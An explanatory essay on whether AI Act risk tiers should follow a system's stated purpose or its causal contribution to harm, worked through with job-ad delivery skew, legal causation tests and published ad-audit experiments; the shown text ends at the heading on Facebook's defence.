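# Should AI Risk Tiers Follow Intended Use or Actual Causal Contribution to Harm?

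## Two ways to sort AI systems by risk

A risk tier is a legal category of AI systems that carries a set level of duties. The best-known law that uses risk tiers is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which assigns a system's tier mostly by what the company behind it says the system is for. Online job ads are an awkward case for that approach. Suppose an employer advertises a warehouse job on a social network and lets the ad be shown to any adult in the region. The platform's software chooses which of those adults see the ad, aiming to get as many clicks as possible. After a week, 75 per cent of its viewers are men. The employer never asked for men, and the platform's engineers built the software to get clicks on ads for shoes and holidays as well as jobs. A regulator has to decide whether to classify such software by its intended purpose or by its effects.

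### What a tier is for

Rules cost money to follow and enforce, and most AI software does little harm, so tiers let a legislature keep its heaviest rules for the systems that need them. In Recital 26 of the AI Act (reproduced on DATUREX's *Recital 26* page), EU lawmakers wrote that the rules should fit "the intensity and scope of the risks". *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) interprets the Act as having lawmakers first weigh the harm a system could do to people's rights against the purpose it serves, then weigh the resulting risk against the burden that rules would place on companies and authorities. Depending on the result, lawmakers ban the system, make companies reduce the risk, or accept the risk and leave the system alone.

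Most of the duties fall on the provider, the party that develops a system and puts it on the market. Some fall on the deployer, the party that uses it. The European Commission's *AI Act* page, an official overview, sets out four levels for systems:

| Level | Examples | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring; emotion recognition at work | Ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover |
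| High risk | CV-sorting software; credit scoring; exam scoring | Risk management, documentation, human oversight, monitoring |
| Limited (transparency) risk | Chatbots; AI-generated images and video | Duty to tell people, or to mark the output |
| Minimal risk | Everything else | Almost none |

The information on fines comes from *EU AI Act prohibited practices*, a guide to the Act. Gasiola and colleagues count only three levels because they agree with legal scholars who do not regard the transparency duties as a separate risk level. General-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products, have their own rules based on the models' capabilities.

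If CV-sorting software sat in the bottom tier, a small company could sell it tomorrow with hardly any paperwork under the Act. In the high-risk tier, the company must first complete a conformity assessment, a formal demonstration that the system meets the legal requirements. Mondaq's *The EU's New High-Risk AI Rulebook* also lists risk management, documentation, human oversight and monitoring among the work it must do before selling. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, these rules will apply to CV sorters and other stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027, and to AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2028.

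A provider has much to gain from a lower tier, and under the Act it makes the first assessment, with an authority supervising. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which companies choose whichever calculation method gives the lowest risk estimate. In one of their examples, a provider assigns zero probability to any harm it has never observed. Such a provider can lower its estimate by collecting less data.

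### Stated purpose

The Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider" (European Commission, *Article 3*). The evidence of that purpose is the instructions for use, the sales material and statements, and the technical documentation. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) call intended purpose "the only relevant determinant" of whether a system falls under the Act's list of high-risk uses.

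Authorities do not have to take a provider's word for its system's intended use. The European Commission wants them to read all the materials together, so a company that promotes its product to recruiters cannot escape the high-risk tier by ruling out hiring in its terms of service. Still, the provider wrote nearly all of the materials that authorities read.

EU lawmakers also looked beyond purpose when they defined the top tier, prohibited practices. The ban on manipulative AI, as quoted on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* page, covers techniques that have "the objective, or the effect" of distorting people's behaviour. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, added a ban on systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. It covers systems that providers intend for this use, as well as systems for which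 such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome if the provider has not put adequate safeguards in place. Purpose matters most in the high-risk tier, which includes CV sorters and might include an ad system.

### Causal contribution

The alternative is to sort systems by their causal contribution to harm: the part of an outcome that would change if the system, or one feature of it, were removed or replaced while the rest stayed the same. As a formula,

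contribution = outcome with the system − outcome with the baseline

where the baseline is whatever would stand in the system's place. In the warehouse example, the outcome is the share of men among those who saw the ad, 75 per cent. One possible baseline is to show the ad to eligible adults at random. If half the eligible adults are men, random choice would give 50 per cent, and the software seems to have added 25 percentage points. But an ad can only reach people who open the site. Suppose men happened to use it more that week, so that a random choice among the people actually online would have given 60 per cent. The contribution is then 15 points. Neither figure is a mistake. They answer different questions, and a regulator who wanted to use causal contribution would have to say in advance which baseline counts.

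A statistical difference between groups is therefore not the same as a causal contribution. Ten of the 25 points in the example come from who was online, and they would remain if the platform switched its software off. Software can also change who sees an ad without producing a visible difference. If it had shown the ad to men and women equally in a week when 60 per cent of the people online were men, the totals would show no gap, though the software had moved the audience by ten points. Some harm also falls equally on both groups. A CV screener that wrongly rejects one good applicant in ten, among men and women alike, contributes to a great deal of harm.

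Foreseeable risk is different again because it is judged in advance. The Act defines risk as a combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. Gasiola and colleagues point out that the probability depends on what one counts, since the chance that a single interaction with a system causes harm may be tiny while the chance that some interaction does so within a year is close to certain. With a one-in-a-million chance each time and ten million independent interactions, the chance of at least one harm is about 99.995 per cent. One finds a causal contribution by comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. A dangerous system may by chance never hurt anyone, and a system that everybody thought harmless may turn out to have been shifting job ads for years.

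Under the law, a provider has to classify its system before the first sale, when there are no real-world effects to measure. The European Commission states in its draft that a system need not be in use to count as high-risk. A tier based on causal contribution would have to rely on trials before release or change once results came in.

A causal contribution also does not establish fault, which depends on whether someone meant harm or was careless. Suppose the employer had put a photo of a man on the ad, and that the software would have reached a balanced audience with a neutral photo, while random delivery would have done so with any photo. Then either changing the photo or replacing the software with random delivery would remove the whole skew. Each contributed 100 per cent of it, and because the two contributions add up to 200 per cent, they cannot be read as shares of blame. They show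 which changes would prevent the harm, but a court or legislature still has to decide who should have made them.

### The same choice in discrimination law

Discrimination law faced this problem decades before AI regulation. An employer who rejects a woman because she is a woman commits intentional discrimination, which US lawyers also call disparate treatment. This category depends on the reason for the decision. The employer in the warehouse example would have committed intentional discrimination if it had told the platform to show the ad only to men.

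Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule produces unequal results for a protected group, and it does not require proof of intent. The leading American case is *Griggs v. Duke Power*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1971. Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two general tests for its better jobs. Black workers met these requirements much less often than white workers, and the company could not show that the requirements were related to job performance. The Supreme Court held the requirements unlawful even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate.

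An unequal result does not settle such a case. Under American employment law the person suing must normally point to a particular practice and show that it causes the gap, which is closer to causal contribution than to a bare comparison of group totals. The employer can then defend the practice as related to the job and necessary for the business. Even if that defence succeeds, the employer can lose by refusing an alternative that would serve it as well with less unequal results. European law has a similar category, indirect discrimination, and likewise allows a neutral rule that puts one group at a disadvantage if the rule is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. (Its other category, direct discrimination, is near to the American idea of intentional discrimination but does not require proof of a motive.)

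A bad effect opens an inquiry in which the employer has to justify itself. High-risk status under the AI Act is milder still, since it imposes duties but leaves the system legal. Basing a tier on effects is therefore less alarming than it might sound. But a court in a discrimination case uses the records to review one employer's past practice, while a tier has to cover a product in advance for everyone who might buy it.

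### Two systems that change places

Suppose a company buys a CV screener that scores every applicant from 1 to 100. The recruiter does not trust it, so she reads all the applications in the order they arrived and makes her list without looking at the scores. The same people would get interviews without the software, so its causal contribution is zero. It is still high-risk by stated purpose, because the provider sells it for selecting job applicants, and the European Commission holds in its draft that human involvement does not change a system's purpose. The Act exempts systems that do not materially influence decisions, but according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, the exemption does not cover any system that profiles people, as a tool that scores applicants on their personal records would.

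This result makes sense because the provider sells the same screener to other companies, and some of their recruiters will interview the ten highest-scoring applicants without reading anything. A system's purpose is the same wherever it is sold, but its causal contribution depends on where it is used and the people around it, so the zero applies only to one office.

By contrast, the software that chose viewers for the warehouse ad ranks low by intended use but high by causal contribution. Its stated purpose is to get clicks for whatever an advertiser wants to promote, which alone would put it near the bottom of the pyramid with other marketing tools. The Act's high-risk list does include targeted job advertising, as the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* notes, so a tool sold for that use would be high-risk, but it is much less clear whether the listing covers software for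 ads of every kind. If the platform showed the ad 10,000 times, the 15-point contribution described earlier would mean that women were shown it 2,500 times, instead of the 4,000 expected from random delivery to the people online. That one ad would move 1,500 showings from women to men, and a thousand similar ads would move 1.5 million. Even so, the Act might require little more of the software's provider than some AI training for its staff.

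## How an ad auction skews an audience nobody chose

The audience for the warehouse ad builds up one impression (a single showing of an ad to one person) at a time, without anyone at the platform choosing it. For each impression, an automatic auction determines which ad to show in the milliseconds before the page loads.

### One impression

First, the employer writes the ad, adds a picture, sets a daily budget and tells the platform that it will pay for clicks. It also chooses who may see the ad, which is called ad targeting. Here, the employer allows every adult in the region.

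A woman in that region now opens the app, which has room for one ad. As Eren, Hondrich and colleagues explain in *Increasing Fairness in Targeted Advertising* (2021), the software first collects every live ad whose targeting covers her, such as the ads for the warehouse job, a shoe shop and a grocery service. Everything from here on is ad delivery, which the platform runs without the advertisers.

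The offers are hard to compare as they stand, because the employer pays per click and the shoe shop may pay per view. The platform therefore predicts how likely this woman is to click on each ad, going by what she and people like her have done before, and uses the prediction to turn every offer into a price for the impression. Meta's *Bidding overview*, the company's guide for developers, has the term "effective bid" for the result. In its simplest form, for an advertiser who pays per click:

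value of 1,000 impressions = price offered per click × predicted clicks per 1,000 impressions

*Discrimination through optimization* (2019), a study of ad delivery on Facebook, quotes the company's explanation that an ad's "total value" also includes a score for quality and relevance. The ad with the highest total wins, so a low bid can beat a high one if the predicted click rate is high enough.

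Platforms also try to spread the employer's budget over the period the employer chose, so the software sometimes holds an ad back from an auction it could have won. Platforms publish little about how they do this. The winning ad then appears on the woman's screen, and if the warehouse ad lost, she has no way of knowing that it was considered.

### How sex gets in

The employer did not mention sex, but its ad can still reach men and women at different rates, even if the platform has no rule about sex. This can happen when enough other advertisers target women. Women then become more expensive to reach, and an advertiser who bids the same amount for everyone loses more of the auctions for women. Researchers call this competitive spillover.

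*Toward Controlling Discrimination in Online Ad Auctions* (2019) gives an example in which an auction skews an audience without any predictions. Two advertisers have $30 each and bid $1 per impression. One wants only women, and the other will take anyone. Male and female visitors alternate, and ties are broken at random. After 40 visits, the advertiser who wanted everyone has spent its budget on 20 men and 10 women. Two-thirds of its audience is male, although it bid the same for every visitor. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) cites a field test by Lambrecht and Tucker in which ads for science and technology jobs went mostly to men because women cost more to reach.

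Sex can also affect delivery through the predictions, which the platform learns from past behaviour. If men have clicked on warehouse jobs more often, the software will predict more clicks from men, perhaps accurately. Corpus and Koenecke list real differences in how often groups click as a separate driver of skew, and report a finding that forcing equal delivery in such a case reduces the platform's performance even if its predictions are perfect. But a prediction may also be wrong, and the auction can then prevent its correction. If the prediction for women is too low and the ad reaches no women, the platform collects no clicks from women that could correct it.

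The prediction draws on the ad's text and picture, even before anyone has seen the ad. *Discrimination through optimization* tested pictures so transparent that people saw a blank white square. Delivery still differed with the hidden image, which suggests that the platform classifies images automatically. An employer who illustrates a job ad with a photo of a man may therefore change who sees it without changing the targeting.

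### Two gaps, each enough alone

Suppose the employer offers $1 per click. The platform predicts 12 clicks per thousand impressions from men and 10 from women, so the employer's bid works out to $12 per thousand impressions for men and $10 for women. The highest rival bid is $9 for men and $12 for women. If we ignore quality scores, the warehouse ad is shown only to men.

One can now remove the two gaps separately, and then together:

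| Change | Men: ad's value against rival bid | Women: ad's value against rival bid | Who sees the ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $12 against $9 | $10 against $12 | Men only |
| Same prediction for all (11 clicks) | $11 against $9 | $11 against $12 | Men only |
| Same rival bid for all ($10.50) | $12 against $10.50 | $10 against $10.50 | Men only |
| Both | $11 against $10.50 | $11 against $10.50 | Everyone |

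Real rival bids vary from one impression to the next, so the ad would usually reach some women and miss some men. The all-or-nothing result here comes from the rule that the highest bid always wins. According to *Individual Fairness in Advertising Auctions through Inverse Proportionality* (2020), that rule turns small differences in bids into very large differences in who sees which ad. If the platform instead held a lottery with chances in proportion to the bids, the ad would reach 57 per cent of the men (12 chances in 21) and 45 per cent of the women (10 in 22).

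Courts usually decide whether an act caused an injury with the "but for" test, under which the act is a cause only if the injury would not have happened without it. The platform can show that women would have missed the ad even with equal predictions, and the rival advertisers can show that women would have missed it even at equal prices. Both are right, so a court that accepted both defences would have to conclude that neither gap caused the skew, even though removing both gaps would eliminate it. The two contributions add up to zero, whereas those of the photo and the software in the earlier example added up to 200 per cent.

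The test does find a cause, though an odd one. Had the employer offered $1.25 per click, the ad would have been worth $15 for men and $12.50 for women, and everyone would have seen it. So the but-for test lets off the two things that differed between men and women and picks out the employer's bid, which was the same for both. (The researchers in *Discrimination through optimization* did find that the same ad reached a smaller share of men as its daily budget rose.)

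*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a more precise remedy, in which the advertiser adjusts its bid to the sex of each user. An offer of $1.21 per click for women alone would win them at $12.10. But as Corpus and Koenecke note, platforms do not let American advertisers use demographic targeting for jobs, housing or credit. This prevents employers from paying extra to reach women as well as from excluding them.

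A regulator can avoid a zero result by removing features in combination as well as singly, or by replacing the whole delivery system. If half the eligible adults are men, the system adds 50 percentage points to the male share compared with random delivery, even though removing either gap alone does not change that share.

### What lawyers and philosophers do with such cases

An outcome is overdetermined when it has two separate causes, each enough to produce it. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) gives the example of a forest where lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, and either would have started the fire. Under a plain but-for test, neither caused it. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) calls the test "painfully inadequate" as a general definition, although many legal texts still endorse it.

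The law professor Richard Wright developed the best-known alternative, the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test, in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985). Under this test, a condition is a cause if some set of actual conditions was enough to produce the result but would not have been enough without it. *The Efficiency Theory of Causation and Responsibility* (Wright, 1987) applies the test to two fires that merge and burn down a house, and finds that each is a cause. If one fire arrives first and destroys the house, only that fire is a cause.

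The ad auction combines the predictions and the prices in a single comparison, like the fires that merge. The predictions of 12 clicks for men and 10 for women guarantee an all-male audience when rivals bid less than $12 for men and more than $10 for women. Without the predictions, those facts about the bids don't guarantee it, so the predictions are a cause. By the same reasoning, the rival bids of $9 for men and $12 for women are also a cause, since they guarantee an all-male audience when the ad is worth more than $9 for men and less than $12 for women.

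Wright separates causation from responsibility. On his reading of the case law, a person whose fire merged with another can escape liability if the other fire was natural and nobody was responsible for it, since the owner would have lost the house even if nobody had done wrong. A platform might similarly argue that shoe shops do nothing wrong by paying more to reach women, and that women would have missed the job ad anyway because of the shops' bids. Under the NESS test, the platform's predictions would still be a cause.

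He also separates causing harm from raising the risk of it. In *Weeks v. McNulty*, an 1898 Tennessee case, a hotel owner had not installed the fire escapes that the law required, and a guest died in a fire. The owner was not liable, because the evidence showed that this guest would not have used them. Yet the missing fire escapes had put every guest at greater risk. A risk tier is more like the law requiring fire escapes than the lawsuit, since it has to apply before any harm occurs.

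In *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes* (2021), Wright reports that academics generally accept the NESS analysis and that courts increasingly do once they hear of it. He has an obvious interest in this claim, but Fumerton and Kress also wrote in *Causation and the Law* (2001) that most scholars thought the NESS analysis better than the classic account by H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré.

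Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist at Cornell, likes the spirit of the test but objects that it leaves "sufficient" undefined. Suppose Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots her dead before the poison works. The poison and the drinking look sufficient for death, which would make Claire a cause. Wright answers that the set of sufficient conditions must also include that Pamela was alive when the poison took effect. Halpern replies that this adds nothing to sufficiency, since Pamela dies either way.

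Halpern and Judea Pearl define causes using equations that state how each variable depends on the others. Their definition allows the but-for test to be applied under a contingency, meaning a permitted change to something else in the model. If rival bids were equal, the skew would depend on the predictions, so the predictions are a cause. Likewise, if the predictions were equal, the skew would depend on the prices, so the prices are also a cause. Halpern and Hana Chockler later added a degree of responsibility, 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the factor. A voter on the winning side of a 6–5 election has responsibility 1, and a voter on the winning side of an 11–0 election has 1/6. In the auction, the gap in predictions and the gap in prices each need one other change, so each has responsibility 1/2. The photo and the software in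 the earlier example each have responsibility 1.

Halpern later tightened the definition in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), so that other variables can be held only at their actual values. Under this version, the lightning and the match together are the cause of the fire, and each is part of that cause. The change matters less than it may seem, because *AUDITA* (2026), a paper on auditing groups of AI agents, proves that the parts of causes under the new definition are exactly the NESS causes in models where adding a factor never undoes the outcome.

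All of this depends on what the causal model includes. In Halpern's framework, a modeller may treat some facts as fixed background, as one usually would the oxygen in a forest fire. Background facts can't be causes, and they can't change in a contingency. If a court treated market prices as background, the predictions would no longer count as a cause either, because their causal role appears only in a contingency where prices change. Halpern considers this dependence a virtue because it shifts the dispute to which model fits the world better. For a regulator, the choice of what to treat as background can determine the outcome of a case.

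### The baseline sets the size

The worked example set both rival bids to $10.50, halfway between $9 and $12. Any common price between $10 and $11 gives the same results. But if both had been $9, the ad would have won the auction for everyone, and the price gap would have passed the but-for test by itself.

Halpern discusses Wright's pollution case, which has the same feature. One defendant discharges 15 units of effluent and another 13, and 14 are enough to cause injury. If the larger polluter could only have discharged all 15 units or none, the other's 13 made no difference. If it could have discharged 4, the other's 13 would have pushed the total past 14, so they count as a cause.

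Later work on harm makes the comparison explicit. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) measures harm against a default action, which must be specified for a question about harm to be complete. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) discusses an old puzzle in which Veronica saves Betty from drowning but breaks her arm. Whether Veronica harmed Betty depends partly on whether one allows that she could have rescued Betty without breaking her arm.

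Suppose 10,000 adults are online, half of them women, and each has one ad space. In the original auction, all 5,000 men see the warehouse ad and no women do.

| Baseline | Women who would have seen the ad |
|---|---|
| The platform does not carry the ad | 0 |
| Same auction, equal predictions | 0 |
| Lottery with chances in proportion to bids | about 2,270 |
| The same 5,000 impressions, spread at random | 2,500 |
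| Same auction, equal predictions and equal rival bids | 5,000 |

Compared with having no ad, the platform benefited men and did not harm women. Discrimination law compares how women fared with how men fared, so it would hardly accept that baseline. The other rows are harder to choose between. Random delivery is simple to state, but it removes differences in interest that some people would call legitimate. Equal prices would require every other advertiser to change its bids.

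Measuring skew also requires choosing a comparison population. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (2024) assumes that an unskewed platform would reach the same fraction of each group in the targeted audience. Corpus and Koenecke worked with a state agency that wanted the audience for its small-business support ads to match the state's population, half men and half women, whereas Meta's own corrective system aims for the mix of eligible users on the platform. If women made up 40 per cent of eligible users, an audience that was 45 per cent female would have too few women by the agency's standard and too many by Meta's. A baseline of known men and women also leaves out Google users whose sex the company cannot infer, and Corpus and Koenecke warn that these users may more often be poor or non-binary.

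### Fair parts, unfair whole

Every party in the warehouse example could defend its own conduct. *Bidding Strategies with Gender Nondiscrimination Constraints for Online Ad Auctions* (2019) calls the result "emergent discrimination", which arises when targeting choices that each look reasonable interact. Dwork and Ilvento prove in *Fairness Under Composition* (2018) that this can happen even if each advertiser meets a strict fairness standard.

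Their standard is individual fairness, which requires that people who are similar for the purpose at hand have similar chances. Suppose Ana and Ben are equally suited to a job, and the employer bids for each of them with probability 0.8. A grocery service bids for Ana with probability 0.6 and for Ben with probability 0.1, which is fair for its own purpose if Ana is much more likely to order groceries. The grocery service wins when both advertisers bid, so Ana sees the job ad only if the employer bids and the grocery service doesn't. The chance of that is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Ben's chance is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is 40 percentage points higher even though the employer treated them identically.

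Dwork and Ilvento prove that whenever two advertisers compete for one space and each has some basis for telling people apart, there are bidding rules that are fair separately but unfair together, whatever method the platform uses to break ties. Not every combination is unfair, but they argue that the problem is common in practice. They also show that components that look unfair can form a fair system, so testing components one at a time can't reliably show whether the whole system is fair. This is a problem for a law like the AI Act, under which each provider assesses its own product. A click predictor could pass every test its maker ran and still help to produce an all-male audience once rival bids came in.

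Whether the outcome is unfair is open to argument. Dwork and Ilvento accept that some differences in bidding are justified, such as those for maternity clothes ads, but think it debatable whether home-goods advertisers act fairly when they pay more to reach women. *Multi-Category Fairness in Sponsored Search Auctions* (2019) uses envy-freeness, the idea that nobody should prefer another person's ads to their own. By that standard, Ana has a complaint if she is looking for work, but not if she prefers the grocery offer.

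Dwork and Ilvento propose a fix that leaves each advertiser's rule unchanged. The platform picks one advertiser at random, and only that advertiser decides whether to bid. If the two advertisers are equally likely to be picked, Ana and Ben both see the job ad with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. Ana's chance rises by 8 percentage points and Ben's falls by 32. The platform would also show about a third fewer ads across these two users, because the space stays empty whenever the chosen advertiser does not bid.

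## Experiments that measured who sees job and housing ads

Outsiders cannot inspect a platform's ad auction, but they can buy ads, and platforms tell advertisers roughly who saw their ads. Most of the public evidence of delivery skew comes from researchers who bought several ads with the same targeting, changed one thing between them and compared the audiences.

### Changing one thing at a time

For *Discrimination through optimization*, Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and their colleagues spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook ads. Facebook could show some of the ads to any adult in the United States. For others, the researchers uploaded random lists of a million valid phone numbers, and Facebook matched about 220,000 users to each list. All the ads in an experiment ran at the same time, so they had the same mix of people online and the same competing advertisers.

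One experiment varied only an ad's daily budget, from $1 to $50. The audience was more than 55 per cent male at the lowest budgets and less than 45 per cent male at the highest. This is consistent with the higher price of showing ads to women.

The researchers then fixed the budget and compared an ad for a bodybuilding site with an ad for a cosmetics site. When the ads had no text and a blank picture, so that only the links differed, their audiences were 48 and 40 per cent male. Adding text and headlines changed little. Once the pictures were added, the bodybuilding ad's audience was more than 75 per cent men and the cosmetics ad's was more than 90 per cent women. In another run, the researchers swapped the pictures after six and a half hours, and within an hour the gender split between the two audiences had almost completely reversed. Men and women were still clicking at about the same rates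 as before the swap, so their reactions are unlikely to explain the change.

That left Facebook's own software, which the researchers tested with the nearly invisible pictures. They chose five pictures likely to appeal to men and five likely to appeal to women, made a 98 per cent transparent copy of each, and showed the ads to themselves to confirm that the copies looked blank. They then ran the ten originals, the ten copies and five truly blank pictures with the same headline, text and link. Among all American adults, the audiences were about 58 per cent male for the men's pictures and 44 per cent male for the women's. The transparent copies reached nearly the same audiences as the originals.

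Changing the picture moved the male share of the audience by about 14 percentage points, whether or not viewers could see the picture. That is a causal contribution, measured against another picture rather than random delivery. The gap was only about four points when the ads went to the phone-number lists. Ali and colleagues had expected a smaller gap there, because a smaller pool gives the software fewer people to choose from. An employer who opens an ad to everyone to be fair may therefore give the software more room to skew who sees it.

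### Ads for jobs and homes

Facebook reports the sex and region of an ad's viewers but not their race, so the researchers used North Carolina's public voter records, which list each voter's race. They uploaded a list of white voters from one group of regions, including Raleigh, and a list of Black voters from another, including Charlotte. They could then count a viewer in Raleigh as white and a viewer in Charlotte as Black. About 10 per cent of delivery fell outside the chosen regions, and the researchers could not assign a race to those viewers.

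Ads for eleven kinds of job ran for 24 hours and targeted the same audience with the same budget, using five different photos for each job. In the most skewed results, ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90 per cent male and 72 per cent white, while the audience for supermarket cashier jobs was 85 per cent female and the audience for taxi jobs was 75 per cent Black. Most of the differences between pairs of jobs remained statistically significant after a correction for the 55 comparisons.

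The evidence on race is weaker than the evidence on sex. In the job test, white voters always came from one set of regions and Black voters from another, so a regional difference, such as more interest in taxi driving in Charlotte than in Raleigh, would look like a racial one. The researchers avoided this problem in their housing test by running every ad a second time with the regions swapped.

The housing ads offered cheap or luxury homes, to rent or to buy. White users made up an estimated 27 per cent of the audience for luxury rentals and 49 per cent of the audience for cheap homes to buy. There was little difference by sex. A control ad that linked to Google and had nothing to do with housing reached an audience similar to that of the luxury rentals. Compared with the voter lists, which were half white and half Black, the luxury rental ad leaned heavily towards Black users and the cheap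 purchase ad was almost balanced. Compared with the control ad, the rental ad was normal and the purchase ad leaned towards white users. Ali and colleagues did not choose between these readings. Black and white voters may differ in how many have Facebook accounts or in when they go online, so the researchers claimed a skew only where ads running together reached different audiences.

The researchers also warned against generalising from their own ads to all ads for lumberjacks or flats. Each job ad had its own text, link and photos, so the test cannot show which of these Facebook's software responded to.

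### The price of reaching women

The budget experiment tested an idea from an earlier field test. Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, had placed a Facebook ad reading "Information about STEM careers" (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) in 191 countries. It was open to men and women aged 18 and over, with a maximum bid of $0.20 per click that they later raised in 29 countries. The following totals come from their data, with impressions in thousands:

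| Age | Impressions, men | Impressions, women | Men's lead | Clicks, men | Clicks, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 747 | 650 | 15% | 1,156 | 1,171 |
| 25–34 | 663 | 496 | 34% | 873 | 758 |
| 35–44 | 412 | 284 | 45% | 501 | 480 |
| 45–54 | 308 | 225 | 37% | 413 | 414 |
| 55–64 | 210 | 176 | 19% | 320 | 363 |
| 65+ | 192 | 153 | 25% | 307 | 321 |
| All | 2,532 | 1,984 | 28% | 3,570 | 3,507 |

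The gap in the number of people reached was probably even wider, because women who saw the ad tended to see it more often than men did.

Lambrecht and Tucker worked through the possible explanations in turn. The software had no reason to think women less likely to click, since women who saw the ad clicked more often than men. Women also use Facebook at least as actively as men. The software might have learned local prejudices about women's work, but the gap was no larger in countries that scored poorly on World Bank measures of women's education, employment and equality. (This check is rough, because many countries had no data and the researchers counted them among the low scorers.)

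The explanation that fit the results was that ads cost more to show to women. Facebook suggests a bid to advertisers for each group they want to reach, and its suggested bids were higher for women than for men, especially in the age group where women were least likely to see the ad relative to men. This may be because women are more likely to buy something after clicking on an ad, as they were in data from an online retailer. The advertiser paid almost the same per click on the careers ad for both sexes, about 12 cents, but that figure covers only the auctions the ad won, so it does not count against the explanation.

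This is an argument by elimination. Lambrecht and Tucker called their study a field test rather than an experiment because nothing in it was randomised, and nobody outside Facebook knows how the company calculates suggested bids. Still, the budget results support the same conclusion, and men also received more impressions when they ran a similar campaign on three other platforms. On Google, according to press coverage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *They modeled this* (2021), $181 bought about 38,000 impressions among men and 29,000 among women.

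Lambrecht and Tucker made a point that matters for tiers based on purpose. They thought publishing the platform's code would not have warned a regulator about the skew, because the code would probably have shown software designed to keep advertisers' costs down. An inspector would also have needed to know what shops were paying to reach young women.

### Jobs with the same requirements

A platform could defend a skewed audience for lumber jobs as job-related, on the ground that more men are qualified for them. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, designed a test to remove this defence. They advertised pairs of real vacancies that had similar requirements, but at employers or in trades with different shares of women:

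| Job | Fewer women | More women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (2% of drivers) | Instacart (over 50% of drivers) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all staff) | Netflix (35% of technical staff) |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (18% at car dealers) | Reeds Jewelers (62% at jewellery shops) |

If ad delivery depended only on qualifications, both ads in a pair should reach about the same share of women. The researchers ran each pair on Facebook and LinkedIn in February 2021, on three audiences, with neutral pictures such as company logos and a budget of $50 per ad.

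On Facebook, ads for the employer or trade with more women reached the more female audience in all nine runs, and every difference was statistically significant. On LinkedIn, eight of the nine runs showed no significant difference, and the ninth showed a barely significant one in the opposite direction.

The LinkedIn result does not rule out a modest skew. LinkedIn does not report viewers' sex, so the researchers used the voter-record method, with men from some counties and women from others. But LinkedIn hides the county when only one or two people there saw the ad. In one run of the delivery ads, this left 474 impressions of the Domino's ad and 426 of the Instacart ad for which they could infer the viewer's sex. Women made up 49 per cent of the Domino's audience and 54 per cent of the Instacart audience. The gap of about five points was in the expected direction, but with so few impressions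 the test could only detect gaps above about six and a half.

The advertiser's choice of objective also seems to account for some of the skew. In the main test, Imana and colleagues asked Facebook to find people likely to act on the ad, as most employers would. They repeated the Facebook ads with the neutral "reach" objective, which asks the platform to show an ad to as many people as possible. The gaps shrank, but in every job category at least two of the three runs still showed a significant skew.

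Sapiezynski, who did not work on this study, praised its design in MIT Technology Review's *Facebook's ad algorithms are still excluding women from seeing jobs* (2021). He said that selling cars and selling jewellery might require different qualifications, but that the difference between delivering pizza and delivering groceries was negligible. Even if the two delivery jobs require the same qualifications, however, women may have been more likely to click on the Instacart ad.

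### Tests in Europe

The campaign group Global Witness ran a simpler test in the United Kingdom in 2021. It placed ads for four real vacancies and, according to The Independent's *Facebook accused of allowing sexist job advertising by campaign group*, specified only that viewers be adults in the UK. Men made up 96 per cent of those who saw the ad for mechanics and 75 per cent of those who saw the ad for pilots. Women made up 95 per cent of the audience for the nursery nurse ad and 77 per cent for the psychologist ad.

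In 2023 the group repeated the test in the UK, France, Ireland, the Netherlands, India and South Africa. Across the six countries, 90.9 per cent of the people who saw the mechanic ads were men and 78.6 per cent of those who saw the preschool teacher ads were women, according to Ekklesia. The Dutch test used nine ads linked to vacancies on the job site Indeed, the Curaçao Chronicle reported. Its most skewed audiences were 97 per cent women for receptionist jobs and 96 per cent men for mechanic jobs, according to Prakken d'Oliveira, the complainants' lawyers. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights and a French regulator later ruled against Meta, Facebook's parent company, on complaints based on the 2023 tests.

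These tests had fewer controls than the academic ones. Global Witness did not match the jobs by qualification, and it asked Facebook to find people likely to click, which makes the software more likely to follow existing habits. But competition from shops' ads or a mostly male online audience would push every ad in the same direction. The mechanic and receptionist ads skewed in opposite directions, so the software must have been responding to something about the ads.

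Global Witness' *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* (2023) raised the concern that the software was "not just replicating, but exacerbating" society's biases. Its data are not enough to test this, because they don't include how many men and women wanted to be mechanics, or even how many would have clicked if Facebook had shown the ad to everyone.

### Facebook's defence

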